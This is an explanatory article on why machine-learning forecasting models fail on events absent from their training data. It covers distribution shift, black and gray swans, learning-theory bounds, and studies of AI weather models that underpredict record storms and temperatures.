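# How AI models perform in unprecedented events, and research to improve them

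## What makes an event new to a trained model

AI models that forecast weather, sales or loan defaults learn how to do so from records of the past. They work well while the future resembles those records. Their accuracy is much harder to be sure of when an event has no close match in the records, such as a pandemic that closes most shops, or a storm that brings a desert city nearly twice the rain of any storm in four decades of data. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution generalisation. Economists and insurers have older terms for it (uncertainty, tail events, black swans), which only partly match the machine-learning ones.

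### What training assumes

A training set consists of pairs: an input x, say the price of a product, and the outcome y that went with it, say the number of units sold. A model f turns each input into a prediction f(x), and a loss function L scores how far the prediction missed. Training adjusts the model until the average loss over the n examples is as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

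Learning theorists call this average the empirical risk. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, an early statement of the theory, treated minimising it as one of two principles for estimating a function from examples. The user of a model cares about the true risk, which is the average loss over all the cases the world might supply, but nobody can compute it. The empirical risk can stand in for the true risk if past examples and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, an assumption that Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) spell out in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. With enough examples, the empirical risk then approaches the true risk, and a model that does well on the old cases will do about as well on the new ones.

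A distribution here means a set of situations and how often each occurs. The training distribution is the one that supplied the training data, and any difference between it and the conditions in which people use the model is a distribution shift. A model can still be right after a shift, but there is no longer reason to expect it to be as accurate as it was in testing. How much this matters depends on what has shifted.

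### A shop and its prices

Statisticians split a distribution into p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the input. Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same, and concept shift is a change in p(y|x).

A shop has always charged between 4 and 6 for a product, and its model has learned the formula demand = 100 − 10 × price, which predicts sales of 60 units at a price of 4, 50 at 5 and 40 at 6. Then costs rise, and the shop starts charging 6 on most days. This is covariate shift, because the mix of prices has changed but customers respond to each price as before. The formula is as accurate at each price as it was, but its average error can change because some prices are now more common. For example, if the formula is off by 1 unit at the lower prices and by 5 units at a price of 6, its average error is 1.4 units when the shop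 charges 6 on one day in ten, as it did in the training data, and 4.6 units when it charges 6 on nine days in ten.

Next the shop tries a price of 12, and the formula predicts sales of −20 units, which is impossible. The price of 12 lies outside the support of the training distribution, the range of inputs that had a non-zero chance of appearing in the training data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines the support more exactly as the set of points for which every open region around the point, however small, has positive probability. For this shop the support runs from 4 to 6, and any prediction beyond it is extrapolation. The error at 12 is easy to spot because the prediction is negative, but at a price of 9 the formula predicts sales of 10 units, which looks sensible and has no more evidence behind it.

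More sales data at prices between 4 and 6 would not show what demand would be at 12. Demand might keep falling until it reaches zero at a price of 10, or it might level off at 40 because the shop has forty regulars who would pay almost anything. Both curves fit every sale the shop made between 4 and 6, but at 12 one predicts no demand and the other predicts 40. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) traces this problem to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Chen and Xia prove more generally that the training distribution determines p(y|x) only for inputs to which it gives some probability. For other inputs, p(y|x) can take any value without contradicting the training distribution, and it cannot be estimated because there are no samples. The usual measure of concept shift, the average gap between the old relation and the new one,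 is therefore undefined for inputs outside the training distribution's support.

Chen and Xia address this by using entropic optimal transport to pair old inputs with new ones, mostly nearby ones. They define the size of the concept shift as the average difference between the outcomes within each pair. This quantity exists even when the two ranges do not overlap, and it lets them bound a model's error under the new conditions by its old error plus a term for each kind of shift, provided that neither the model's output nor the loss changes too steeply. However, the calculation needs outcomes from the new conditions, so it cannot measure the shift caused by an unprecedented event until those data arrive.

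The last change is a lockdown. The price is 5, which is ordinary for the shop, but people are stocking up at home and demand is 200 instead of 50. The formula still returns 50. This is concept shift. The definition in *Drift Happens* (2026) makes explicit that identical inputs can go with different outcomes at different times, so a check on the prices alone would find nothing unusual. In forecasting, where the data are series of numbers over time, *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) attributes covariate shift to causes such as seasons and replaced sensors, and concept shift to outside interventions and changes of regime. A regime is a period in which the relations between variables stay roughly constant. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) found little research aimed specifically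 at concept shift in such data.

Which category the lockdown belongs to, though, depends on the model's inputs. If the shop's data includes a column that reads 0 on normal days and 1 during a lockdown, every training example has a 0, so the first lockdown day is an input outside the support. The extra column moves the same event from one category to the other. It makes the novelty visible, but it doesn't change the customers or tell the model what they will do. Real shocks also mix the categories. For example, a lockdown may raise demand and push the price to 12 in the same week.

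An input or condition is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is absent from the training distribution or extremely rare in it. Usage varies, however. Tamang and colleagues apply the term after any distribution shift, and they extend "concept shift" to cover new categories, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox.

### Rare events, gray swans and black swans

An event can be rare without being new to a model. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) separately review extremes that are uncommon but occur in the training data and record-breaking extremes whose magnitude exceeds anything in the training period. A model has at least a few examples of a once-in-a-decade heatwave, but it must extrapolate to forecast a record. Records matter in practice because a warming climate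 breaks them much more often than a stable one would.

Weather researchers call such an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the record. Lin and Emanuel, the climate scientists who brought the term into their field, meant the historical record. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the term for events absent from a particular model's training data. A gray swan can develop from conditions close to those of an ordinary event. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The resulting simulated storm had a track like that of Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and a lower central pressure than Sandy's.

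A black swan is a highly consequential event that nobody had thought to consider. The writer Nassim Taleb popularized the term, and people now use it for almost any nasty surprise. Defining it properly requires an older distinction.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) identified three sources of probabilities. The probabilities for a fair die can be calculated from its symmetry. The probability of a house fire has to be found by counting, so an insurer groups similar houses and tallies how many burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has to rely on an estimate. The manufacturer may even put a number on how far to trust that estimate, but the decision is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases to count. Knight proposed calling measurable uncertainty "risk" and keeping the word "uncertainty" for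 the unmeasurable kind.

A trained model's probabilities are like an insurer's because they are based, however indirectly, on frequencies, in this case those in the training data. When an input is very different from anything in that data, the model still returns a number between 0 and 1 that looks just like its other probabilities. Knight made the same complaint about human confidence in 1921. He noted that people express an estimate as a proper fraction, as they would a probability, even when they have no set of similar cases to base it on.

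Later writers also separate uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but not their probabilities, from deep uncertainty, where they cannot list all the events. Spitz and Desbiey make this distinction in *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, drawing on the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. In this scheme, a smoker's chance of lung cancer is a risk, and whether another global pandemic will emerge is an uncertainty.

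*Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Barth and Schreft (2025), classifies events by much the same steps. Barth and Schreft object that Taleb's usage conflates rarity with unpredictability. To call an event rare, people must already know it is possible and have some idea of how often it happens. A hundred-year storm therefore cannot be a black swan, because it has a place in a known distribution and an insurer can price it. Barth and Schreft focus on whether an event was knowable beforehand, and they sort high-impact events by what people knew. They call events with smaller effects ducks. In the table, "models" means anyone's working account of cause and effect, not only trained models.

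| Class in Barth and Schreft | Knowledge before the event | What happens to existing models | Their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| White swan | Event known, likelihood known or possible to estimate | They hold within tolerances | 1997 Asian financial crisis; Treasury market disruption of March 2020 |
| Grey swan | Event known, likelihood unknown | They need substantial recalibration | 1987 stock market crash; 2003 SARS outbreak |
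| Black swan | Nobody conceived of it as possible | They prove to be missing or wrong in critical ways | 2008–09 financial crisis; COVID-19 pandemic |

Events can move between these classes. Once a black swan has occurred, people know that such events are possible, so later instances are grey, and with enough instances they become white. Events can also move the other way. Bank runs were about as well understood as any financial event until Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, which revealed that online banking and the growth of uninsured deposits had changed how runs unfold. In terms of the shop example, this was a familiar input with a new outcome.

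Barth and Schreft use "grey swan" differently from weather researchers. A weather gray swan by definition has no precedent in the record, but theirs may well have precedents, since there had been stock market crashes before 1987.

Which events count as black swans is also less clear than the table suggests. Several commentators called COVID-19 a black swan, others called it grey, and Taleb called it white because something like it was certain to happen. Barth and Schreft concede that experts had long warned of a pandemic, but count it as black because it overturned common beliefs about how fast a disease spreads and how supply chains depend on one another. Their test for borderline cases is based on official intervention, news coverage, coordination between countries, adaptation by firms, and new legislation. These all measure how people reacted, so one can apply the test only afterwards,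 and a foreseen event with a large enough reaction might pass it. Barth and Schreft use the distinction between knowable and unknowable events to argue for policies that favour resilience over prediction. It is more useful for that than for telling in advance what kind of event a model is about to face.

### New to which record?

Taleb held that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were one for most people but not for those who planned them. Barth and Schreft reasonably reject this view because they want a definition that a regulator can apply to the whole financial system. Taleb's view fits trained models better, because each model has its own training data, which often cover much less than people know. Historians can describe pandemics back to the sixth century, but a retailer's sales data from 2015 through 2019 include none.

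*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines two AI weather models and the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rain averaged over a 100 by 100 kilometre square around the city reached a 12-hour peak of 60 millimetres, while the highest value for that square in the models' training period was 33 millimetres. But the models had trained on global data, which included many storms of the same dynamical type between 20 and 50 degrees north, with as much rain or more. The paper therefore calls the Dubai storm a "regional" gray swan. A model might forecast it by extrapolating from weaker local storms, or by applying what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere, which the paper calls translocation.

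The measurements also showed a subtler kind of novelty. The southerly wind at Dubai was strong and the humidity was high, but neither was unprecedented. Their combination, which carried an extraordinary amount of moisture north, had no local precedent. Checking one variable at a time would have missed this. The support of the training data depends on combinations of inputs, so a model with hundreds of inputs can be outside it even when every reading is within its usual range.

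The same event can also be new to one model and familiar to another of identical design. In their cyclone study, Sun and colleagues deleted the strongest storms from the training data of some copies of a model and left them in for others. Whether an event is new also depends on what counts as similar. Knight wrote that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so one can always find a class of similar cases by defining similarity loosely enough. Dubai's storm may have precedents in other regions, depending on whether those storms were similar in their physics, regardless of location.

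Finance and supply chains are exposed to new events because their own activity makes past data outdated. Barth and Schreft describe the financial system as a complex adaptive system, a large network whose members and links change as they interact, so knowledge of how it works today is already going out of date. Long chains of suppliers and a shared dependence on a few technology vendors add connections that no single firm can fully observe. A shock can travel along these connections to a business whose own data contain nothing like it.

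## Why learned models go wrong outside their training data

Forecasts for conditions absent from the training data go wrong for several reasons, which often occur together and call for different remedies.

### Many rules fit the same data

Many functions can fit the same data and disagree elsewhere. The shop's two demand curves, for example, agreed between 4 and 6 but disagreed at 12. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a more abstract example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0, though most people would guess 0. One of them returns the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by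 19, which is 9 when x is 0.

According to a version of the No Free Lunch theorems, no learning method beats guessing on inputs outside its training data when results are averaged over all possible functions. A method that does better in practice must favour some functions over others before it receives any data. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias. The first such preference cannot come from experience with earlier problems, because generalising from those problems to the next one is also a learning problem and requires an inductive bias of its own.

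Goodman's puzzle is about which explanation to prefer when several fit the data. Something is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far has matched both "green" and "grue", so the evidence supports both descriptions equally. The usual reply is that "green" is simpler, but Goodman answered that simplicity depends on vocabulary. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date, then green) would find "green" contrived, because they would have to mention a date to define it.

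Aaronson and colleagues restate the puzzle for a classifier that learns from photos of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. One rule that fits these photos is to identify the animal. Another is to identify the animal, then give the opposite answer if the pixel isn't red. Both rules are right on every training photo, but the second is wrong whenever the pixel is another colour.

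Their solution is to prefer sparse rules, which depend on few features. The sensible rule needs only the animal, while the other also needs the pixel. They prove that sparse rules can carry over to new conditions. Suppose the true rule uses at most k of the n available features, and the learner considers only rules that also use at most k. With enough examples, it is very likely that every rule considered that fits all the examples will also have a low error in the new conditions, provided that the features used by that rule and the true rule, taken together, have the same joint distribution as before. Everything else may change arbitrarily. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of n, so adding many irrelevant features requires few extra examples.

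Because of this proviso, the theorem protects a model only against novelty in features that neither rule uses, like the colour of a pixel. It gives no guarantee when a relevant feature takes a new value, as when the shop's price goes to 12 or a lockdown begins. It also takes the list of features as given, which Goodman disputed. Aaronson and colleagues extend the result to features that are weighted sums of the original ones, but "grue" is not a weighted sum of colour and date, so Goodman's objection still stands.

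They also used US census data to train a simple model on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They varied how many of 711 data columns the model used, then tested it on Texans. Accuracy in Texas was highest, at 86.8%, with about 102 columns, and fell to 77.3% with about 702. Accuracy on Californians held back from training was almost the same in both cases, at 87.5% and 87.6%, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem. Using fewer columns did not always help, since a model with 8 columns was right 81.7% of the time in Texas. The experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test it, because nobody knows which features the true rule for income uses.

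### Features that only accompanied the outcome

In the cat and dog photos, the red pixel carried no information, so using it would not have improved predictions. A worse case is a spurious feature, which predicts the outcome in the training data only because of how those data arose. Image classifiers trained to tell water birds from land birds often rely on whether the background contains water. Most water birds in the training photos are on water, so relying on the background lowers the average loss, but the classifier then fails on a duck in a field.

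Businesses can easily make the same mistake. Imagine a lender whose records come from a decade in which airlines grew steadily. Its model might treat a job at an airline as a sign of a safe borrower. Borrowers repay loans from a steady income, which airline jobs provided throughout that decade. If a pandemic then grounds most flights, the model will still rate airline workers as safe even after they lose their pay. More records from the same decade would make the model more confident without correcting the error.

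*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attributes spurious features to combinations missing from the training data. If every camel in a collection of photos is in a desert, a model has no examples from which to learn to separate the animal from its surroundings. Some training methods look for relations that hold across several environments, and others focus on the group with the worst errors, but both need data in which the combination varies at least a little, such as a few photos of camels on grass.

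### How different models extrapolate

Even when a model has the right features, its predictions beyond the range of its training data depend largely on its design. Suppose a model is trained on examples of the curve y = x², spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 10, and is then asked to predict y at x = 20. The correct answer is 400.

| Model | What it does beyond x = 10 | Prediction at x = 20 |
|---|---|---|
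| Decision tree | Repeats the average outcome of its last interval | About 100 |
| Straight line of best fit | Continues the line 10x − 16.7 | About 183 |
| ReLU network that keeps the slope it had at the edge | Adds 20 for each further unit of x | About 300 |
| Formula with a squared term | Continues the curve | 400 |

A decision tree cuts the input range into intervals and predicts the average training outcome in each. It can therefore never predict more than the largest outcome it saw, which here is 100. Forests and boosted trees, which combine many such trees, also go flat beyond the data. (Averaging causes a related problem in other models, which tend to shrink their forecasts of extremes towards the mean.)

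A ReLU network consists of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so it builds curves out of straight pieces. Xu and colleagues proved that such a network's predictions quickly approach a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction. The proof covers an idealised network with two layers, infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range. The theorem does not fix the slope of the line, so calculating the 300 in the table also requires assuming that the network keeps the slope of x² at the edge of the training range, which is 20, though a line of any slope eventually falls far below x².

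None of these designs is best in general. If the true curve levelled off at 100 beyond x = 10, the tree would be right and the squared formula would be off by 300. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their building blocks resemble the function they are learning. For example, two-layer networks built from squaring units extrapolated a quadratic, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking the units produces higher powers. Choosing the right design therefore requires knowing the function's shape or finding it by a long search, which is the argument for building known laws into models.

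In the same paper, Xu and colleagues also showed that ReLU networks can extrapolate a linear relation if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant throughout training, the errors outside the training range were much larger, even though the true relation was still linear. The shop's lockdown column is this kind of input, because it was 0 on every day of the training data.

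### A bound for learning across domains

Can anyone say in advance how bad the errors will be? The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to rules that give a yes-or-no answer. The source is the domain that supplied the training data, and the target is the one where people use the rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that the learner is choosing from satisfies

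target error ≤ source error + ½D + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The source error is the share of cases the rule gets wrong under the old conditions. It is the part that ordinary training reduces.

D measures how much the two domains differ with respect to this class of rules. For any two rules in the class, we can compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target, and ½D is the largest difference across all pairs. If the pair with the largest difference disagrees on 3% of source inputs and 23% of target inputs, ½D is 20 percentage points. D is therefore large when two rules agree during training but often disagree afterwards, which is the danger in the cat and dog example. Estimating D requires inputs from both domains but no outcomes. Researchers train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, and the more easily it succeeds,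 the larger the divergence.

The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating D from samples. It shrinks as the number of inputs sampled from each domain, m, grows, and it increases with v, which measures how flexible the class of rules is.

The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single rule in the class could achieve. If λ is large, no rule in the class works well in both domains, and training on the source alone is unlikely to find one that works in the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds similar terms throughout the later bounds and notes that measuring λ usually requires some outcomes from the target.

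Suppose the shop's price is 5 both before and after the lockdown begins, and a model must predict whether the shop will sell more than 100 units. The answer is always no before the lockdown and always yes once it begins. D is zero because the prices have not changed, and the source error is zero too. But any rule based on price alone must be wrong in one of the two periods, so λ is 1 and the bound on the target error is 100%. That matches the true error, but nobody could have calculated λ before the lockdown began.

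The bound can also be high for a classifier that works well. If the class includes a rule that swaps its answer when the pixel is not red, that rule and the sensible one never disagree in training and always disagree on photos with a yellow pixel. ½D is then 1, its maximum, and the bound is useless even for a classifier that ignores the pixel. Aaronson and colleagues built their theorem on the relevant features alone partly to avoid this problem, but every such theorem needs some condition of this kind. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) starts from the point that success depends on similarities between the two distributions. As with Chen and Xia's measure of shift, the data needed to estimate D for an unprecedented event become available only when the event happens.

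### When crises become more common

Sometimes the new conditions are not strange in themselves, just more frequent than before. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, treats this case with a model of two regimes, calm and crisis. Let R0 be a forecasting model's average loss in calm periods and R1 its average loss in crises. Let π be the share of crisis periods in the training data, and p01 the probability that a calm period is followed by a crisis. The average loss over the training mix is (1 − π)R0 + πR1. The expected loss one step ahead, starting from calm, is (1 − p01)R0 + p01R1. Subtracting the first from the second gives

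gap = (p01 − π)(R1 − R0)

Poudel's algebra is right, but p01 is only the chance that a crisis follows a calm period. Suppose calm turns into crisis 1% of the time and crisis into calm 9% of the time. In the long run 10% of periods are crises, so a long history gives π = 0.10 while p01 is only 0.01. The one-step gap is then negative, because the period after a calm one is safer than the average period in the record. Under Poudel's assumptions, if crises are harder to forecast, this gap can never be positive for unweighted historical data. Describing a model that is used when crises are more frequent than in its training data requires replacing p01 with the share of crises that occur during use, as Poudel does in a footnote and in the experiments.

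Suppose crises make up 2% of the training data and 10% of the period of use, and the model's loss is 1 in calm periods and 9 in crises. The average loss is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 9 = 1.16 in training and 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 9 = 1.80 in use. The gap of 0.64 equals the increase in the share of crises (0.08) times the extra loss in a crisis (8).

The gap depends partly on the model, because R1 − R0 does. A better model that cuts the crisis loss from 9 to 5 halves the gap to 0.32. The formula therefore doesn't support Poudel's conclusion that the gap "is not the model's fault" and that the remedy is to change the mix of training data rather than switch to another kind of model. The paper also suggests that the more flexible models in its simulations partly absorbed the difference between regimes, which is further evidence that the choice of model matters. Poudel uses the Ben-David bound to derive an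 upper limit on the gap that doesn't depend on the individual model.

The gap between training loss and loss in use is also a poor target, because a model that performs equally badly in normal periods and crises, with a loss of 9 in both, has no gap. Reweighting the training data to contain 10% crises also removes the gap, but if the model doesn't change, this only raises the training loss to 1.80 and leaves the loss in use the same. Reweighting helps only if it leads training to a model that handles crises better.

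Poudel tested the idea on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, using five kinds of model to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day. Each model was trained on eight years of data at a time and tested on the following two. A penalty based on the change in the share of crises, calculated with the share that actually occurred, had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the gap. Part of that correlation is built in, because the measured gap contains the same change in share as a factor. The more useful result is that when Poudel estimated the penalty from the training data alone, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero, because eight years of prices were almost no help in predicting how many crisis days the next two would bring.

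The formula assumes that future crises resemble past ones, so that R1 stays the same. It therefore covers a change in how often crises happen, but not new kinds of crisis. Poudel also proves a result for training data that contain no crises at all. As in the grue example, but with a crisis in place of the date, two worlds can produce identical calm data and still have different crises. A learner can't tell which world it is in, so in at least one of them it must do worse than the best possible rule, by an amount that more calm data can't reduce.

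### Is the problem unsolvable?

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) goes much further. It mainly argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but the argument would apply to any attempt to forecast a complex system from its past. It depends on the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all the histories that could have happened.

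The physicist Ole Peters uses a gamble as an example of a process that is not ergodic. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their earlier wealth, so a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the group's expected wealth is about 130 times its initial stake, while the typical player has about 0.5% of their stake left.

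Landgrebe and Smith argue that the guarantees of learning theory depend on a fixed distribution. Organisms, societies and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour is not ergodic, they say, so events outside the training distribution will keep occurring. They conclude that low error on past data doesn't guarantee low error in future, and that no one can build adequate models of such systems. They also correctly answer the common reply that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. That theorem concerns a fixed function on a bounded range, and doesn't ensure that training will find the approximation. For example, a network can match x² as closely as one likes between 0 and 10 and still predict 300 at 20, where the correct value is 400.

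Forecasts suffer when the relations they rely on change, which can happen whether or not a process is ergodic. Suppose one of two bent coins is picked at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and then tossed forever. The process is not ergodic, because the share of heads in each history settles at 90% or 10%, while the average over histories is 50%. But a model given a few dozen tosses will forecast the rest about as well as anyone could. Poudel's alternation of calm and crisis is ergodic, yet a model trained on a calm stretch of it can still fail badly when a crisis changes those relations.

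The disagreement is about how much stays the same when conditions change. In the gamble, wealth drifts but the two multipliers and their odds never change, so a model of those would stay accurate indefinitely. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems are not like this. Some of their structure does persist, though. Air obeys the same physics in a record storm as in an ordinary one, and a warehouse cannot ship goods it does not have, whatever the state of the economy. Other relations are much less stable, particularly in markets, where people change their behaviour in response to the models. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and a forecaster rarely needs more than that. They also hold that human brains respond adequately to such processes without preparation. If so, something in past experience must carry over to new situations, and they would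 need a separate argument to show that no machine could learn it. Their case establishes that there is no general guarantee, but it falls well short of showing that useful forecasts are impossible.

### A faulty algorithm or missing information?

If some structure persists outside the training data, a model may fail either because its algorithm missed information in the data or because the data never contained what it needed. Ebtekar and colleagues propose telling these cases apart by asking what an ideal learner would have done with the same information.

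The ideal learner defined by Ebtekar and colleagues is a form of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method from the 1960s. It predicts by combining every computer program that could have produced the data so far, with shorter programs given more weight (each extra bit halves it). Ebtekar and colleagues also let the programs use everything else the learner has access to, such as stored files or the web, which they call the learner's information vantage point. They prove that another method can beat the ideal by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the outcomes that the vantage point lacks. The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds for both ergodic and non-ergodic processes. It shows that no method available from the same vantage point would have been much better, though the ideal learner may still be inaccurate.

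If the ideal learner would avoid the classifier's mistake with the water birds, a better general-purpose algorithm could avoid it too. If the ideal learner would make the same mistake, the problem lies in the training data, and researchers should add what people know about birds that the data leave out. For the shop's first lockdown day, an ideal learner that had only prices and sales would presumably also forecast about 50 units, so the fault would lie in the data. With news reports and the history of earlier epidemics, the same learner might do much better. Whether the algorithm or the data is at fault therefore depends on what information counts as available, and a firm partly decides that by choosing what to collect.

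Nobody can run the test exactly, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. The guarantee also applies only when forecasts are scored by log loss, which penalises a forecaster according to how little probability it gave to what happened. It doesn't hold for a simple count of right and wrong answers, and this limit matters when a forecast leads to a single decision, such as whether to place an order. In practice, one can try several very different algorithms on the same data. If one avoids the error without outside hints, the data contained enough information to avoid it. If they all fail, information may be missing, or the right algorithm may not have been among those tried.

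## Weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather is an especially clear test of how AI models handle new events, because the laws of physics do not change during record-breaking events. Data are also plentiful, and anyone can check a forecast within days. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physical model, and they typically use its data from 1979 onwards.

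AI weather models can also be compared with a strong conventional model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The IFS calculates the weather from the equations of atmospheric motion. If it forecasts an unprecedented event that an AI model misses, the event was predictable, and the miss is due to the AI model or its training data.

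### Deleting the strongest storms

Researchers can also create a gray swan by deleting events from the training data. Sun and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses its own prediction as the next input. They measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They tested the model on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hectopascals (hPa) for at least 12 hours, which corresponds roughly to Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale.

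The researchers made five versions of the 1979–2015 training data and trained five networks on each version, with different random starting weights, which gave 25 models.

| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the data, sparing all Category 3–5 storms | About as good as with the full data |
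| No strong storms | Every moment with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics (also a quarter of the data) | Much too weak |
| No strong Western Pacific storms | Moments below 988 hPa in that basin | In that basin, better than with no strong storms but worse than with the full data |
| No strong North Atlantic storms | Moments below 988 hPa in that basin | In that basin, likewise in between |

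The 988 hPa limit removes storms of roughly Category 3 and above. The random version shows that the models did not fail simply because they had less data.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 illustrates the failure. Its winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. For each version of the training data, Sun and colleagues ran five networks from 51 slightly different starting conditions, producing 255 forecasts. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full or random data took Lee below 970 hPa, about a day late. When the training data had no strong storms, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on those networks would have expected a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

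The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When a forecast began after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, which put the starting conditions outside the training data, the networks weakened the storm towards the range they had been trained on.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well, since a storm's track depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

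The training data still included many mid-latitude storms with low pressure, but these did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Strong cyclones from another tropical basin did help. Networks trained without strong storms in one basin still forecast that all the test storms there would intensify, and predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. Learning from storms in another region is the translocation that an earlier section described for the Dubai rainstorm, and it seems to require that those storms work in the same way.

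Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limit because they learn in a similar way, but they tested only FourCastNet, an early model that needs relatively little compute. The experiment is also harsher than most real cases. It leaves a gap of 18 hPa between the strongest tropical storms in the training data and the weakest test storm, whereas a real record may beat the old one by much less.

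### The records of 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined records that occurred naturally, without altering the training data. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into cells of 0.25 degrees. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Conditions in 2020 broke these records in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. A case is one cell at one time, so a single heatwave counts as many cases.

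The study compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the IFS. Over the whole year, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

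The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and the errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data. HRES showed much less of this pattern.

The AI models also forecast too few records, and they tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. Agreement between two of these models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

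### Squared errors and averages

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts* appeared in April 2026. By October, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) had challenged its explanation for the AI models' weaker performance. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue that much of this apparent weakness comes from comparing two different kinds of forecast.

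The three AI models in the 2020 test each produce a single forecast, and such models are usually trained to minimise the squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose tomorrow's high has a 90% chance of being 30 degrees and a 10% chance of being 40. The mean is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 31. A forecast of 31 has an expected squared error of 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9, compared with 0.1 × 10² = 10 for a forecast of 30, even though the high will not be 31.

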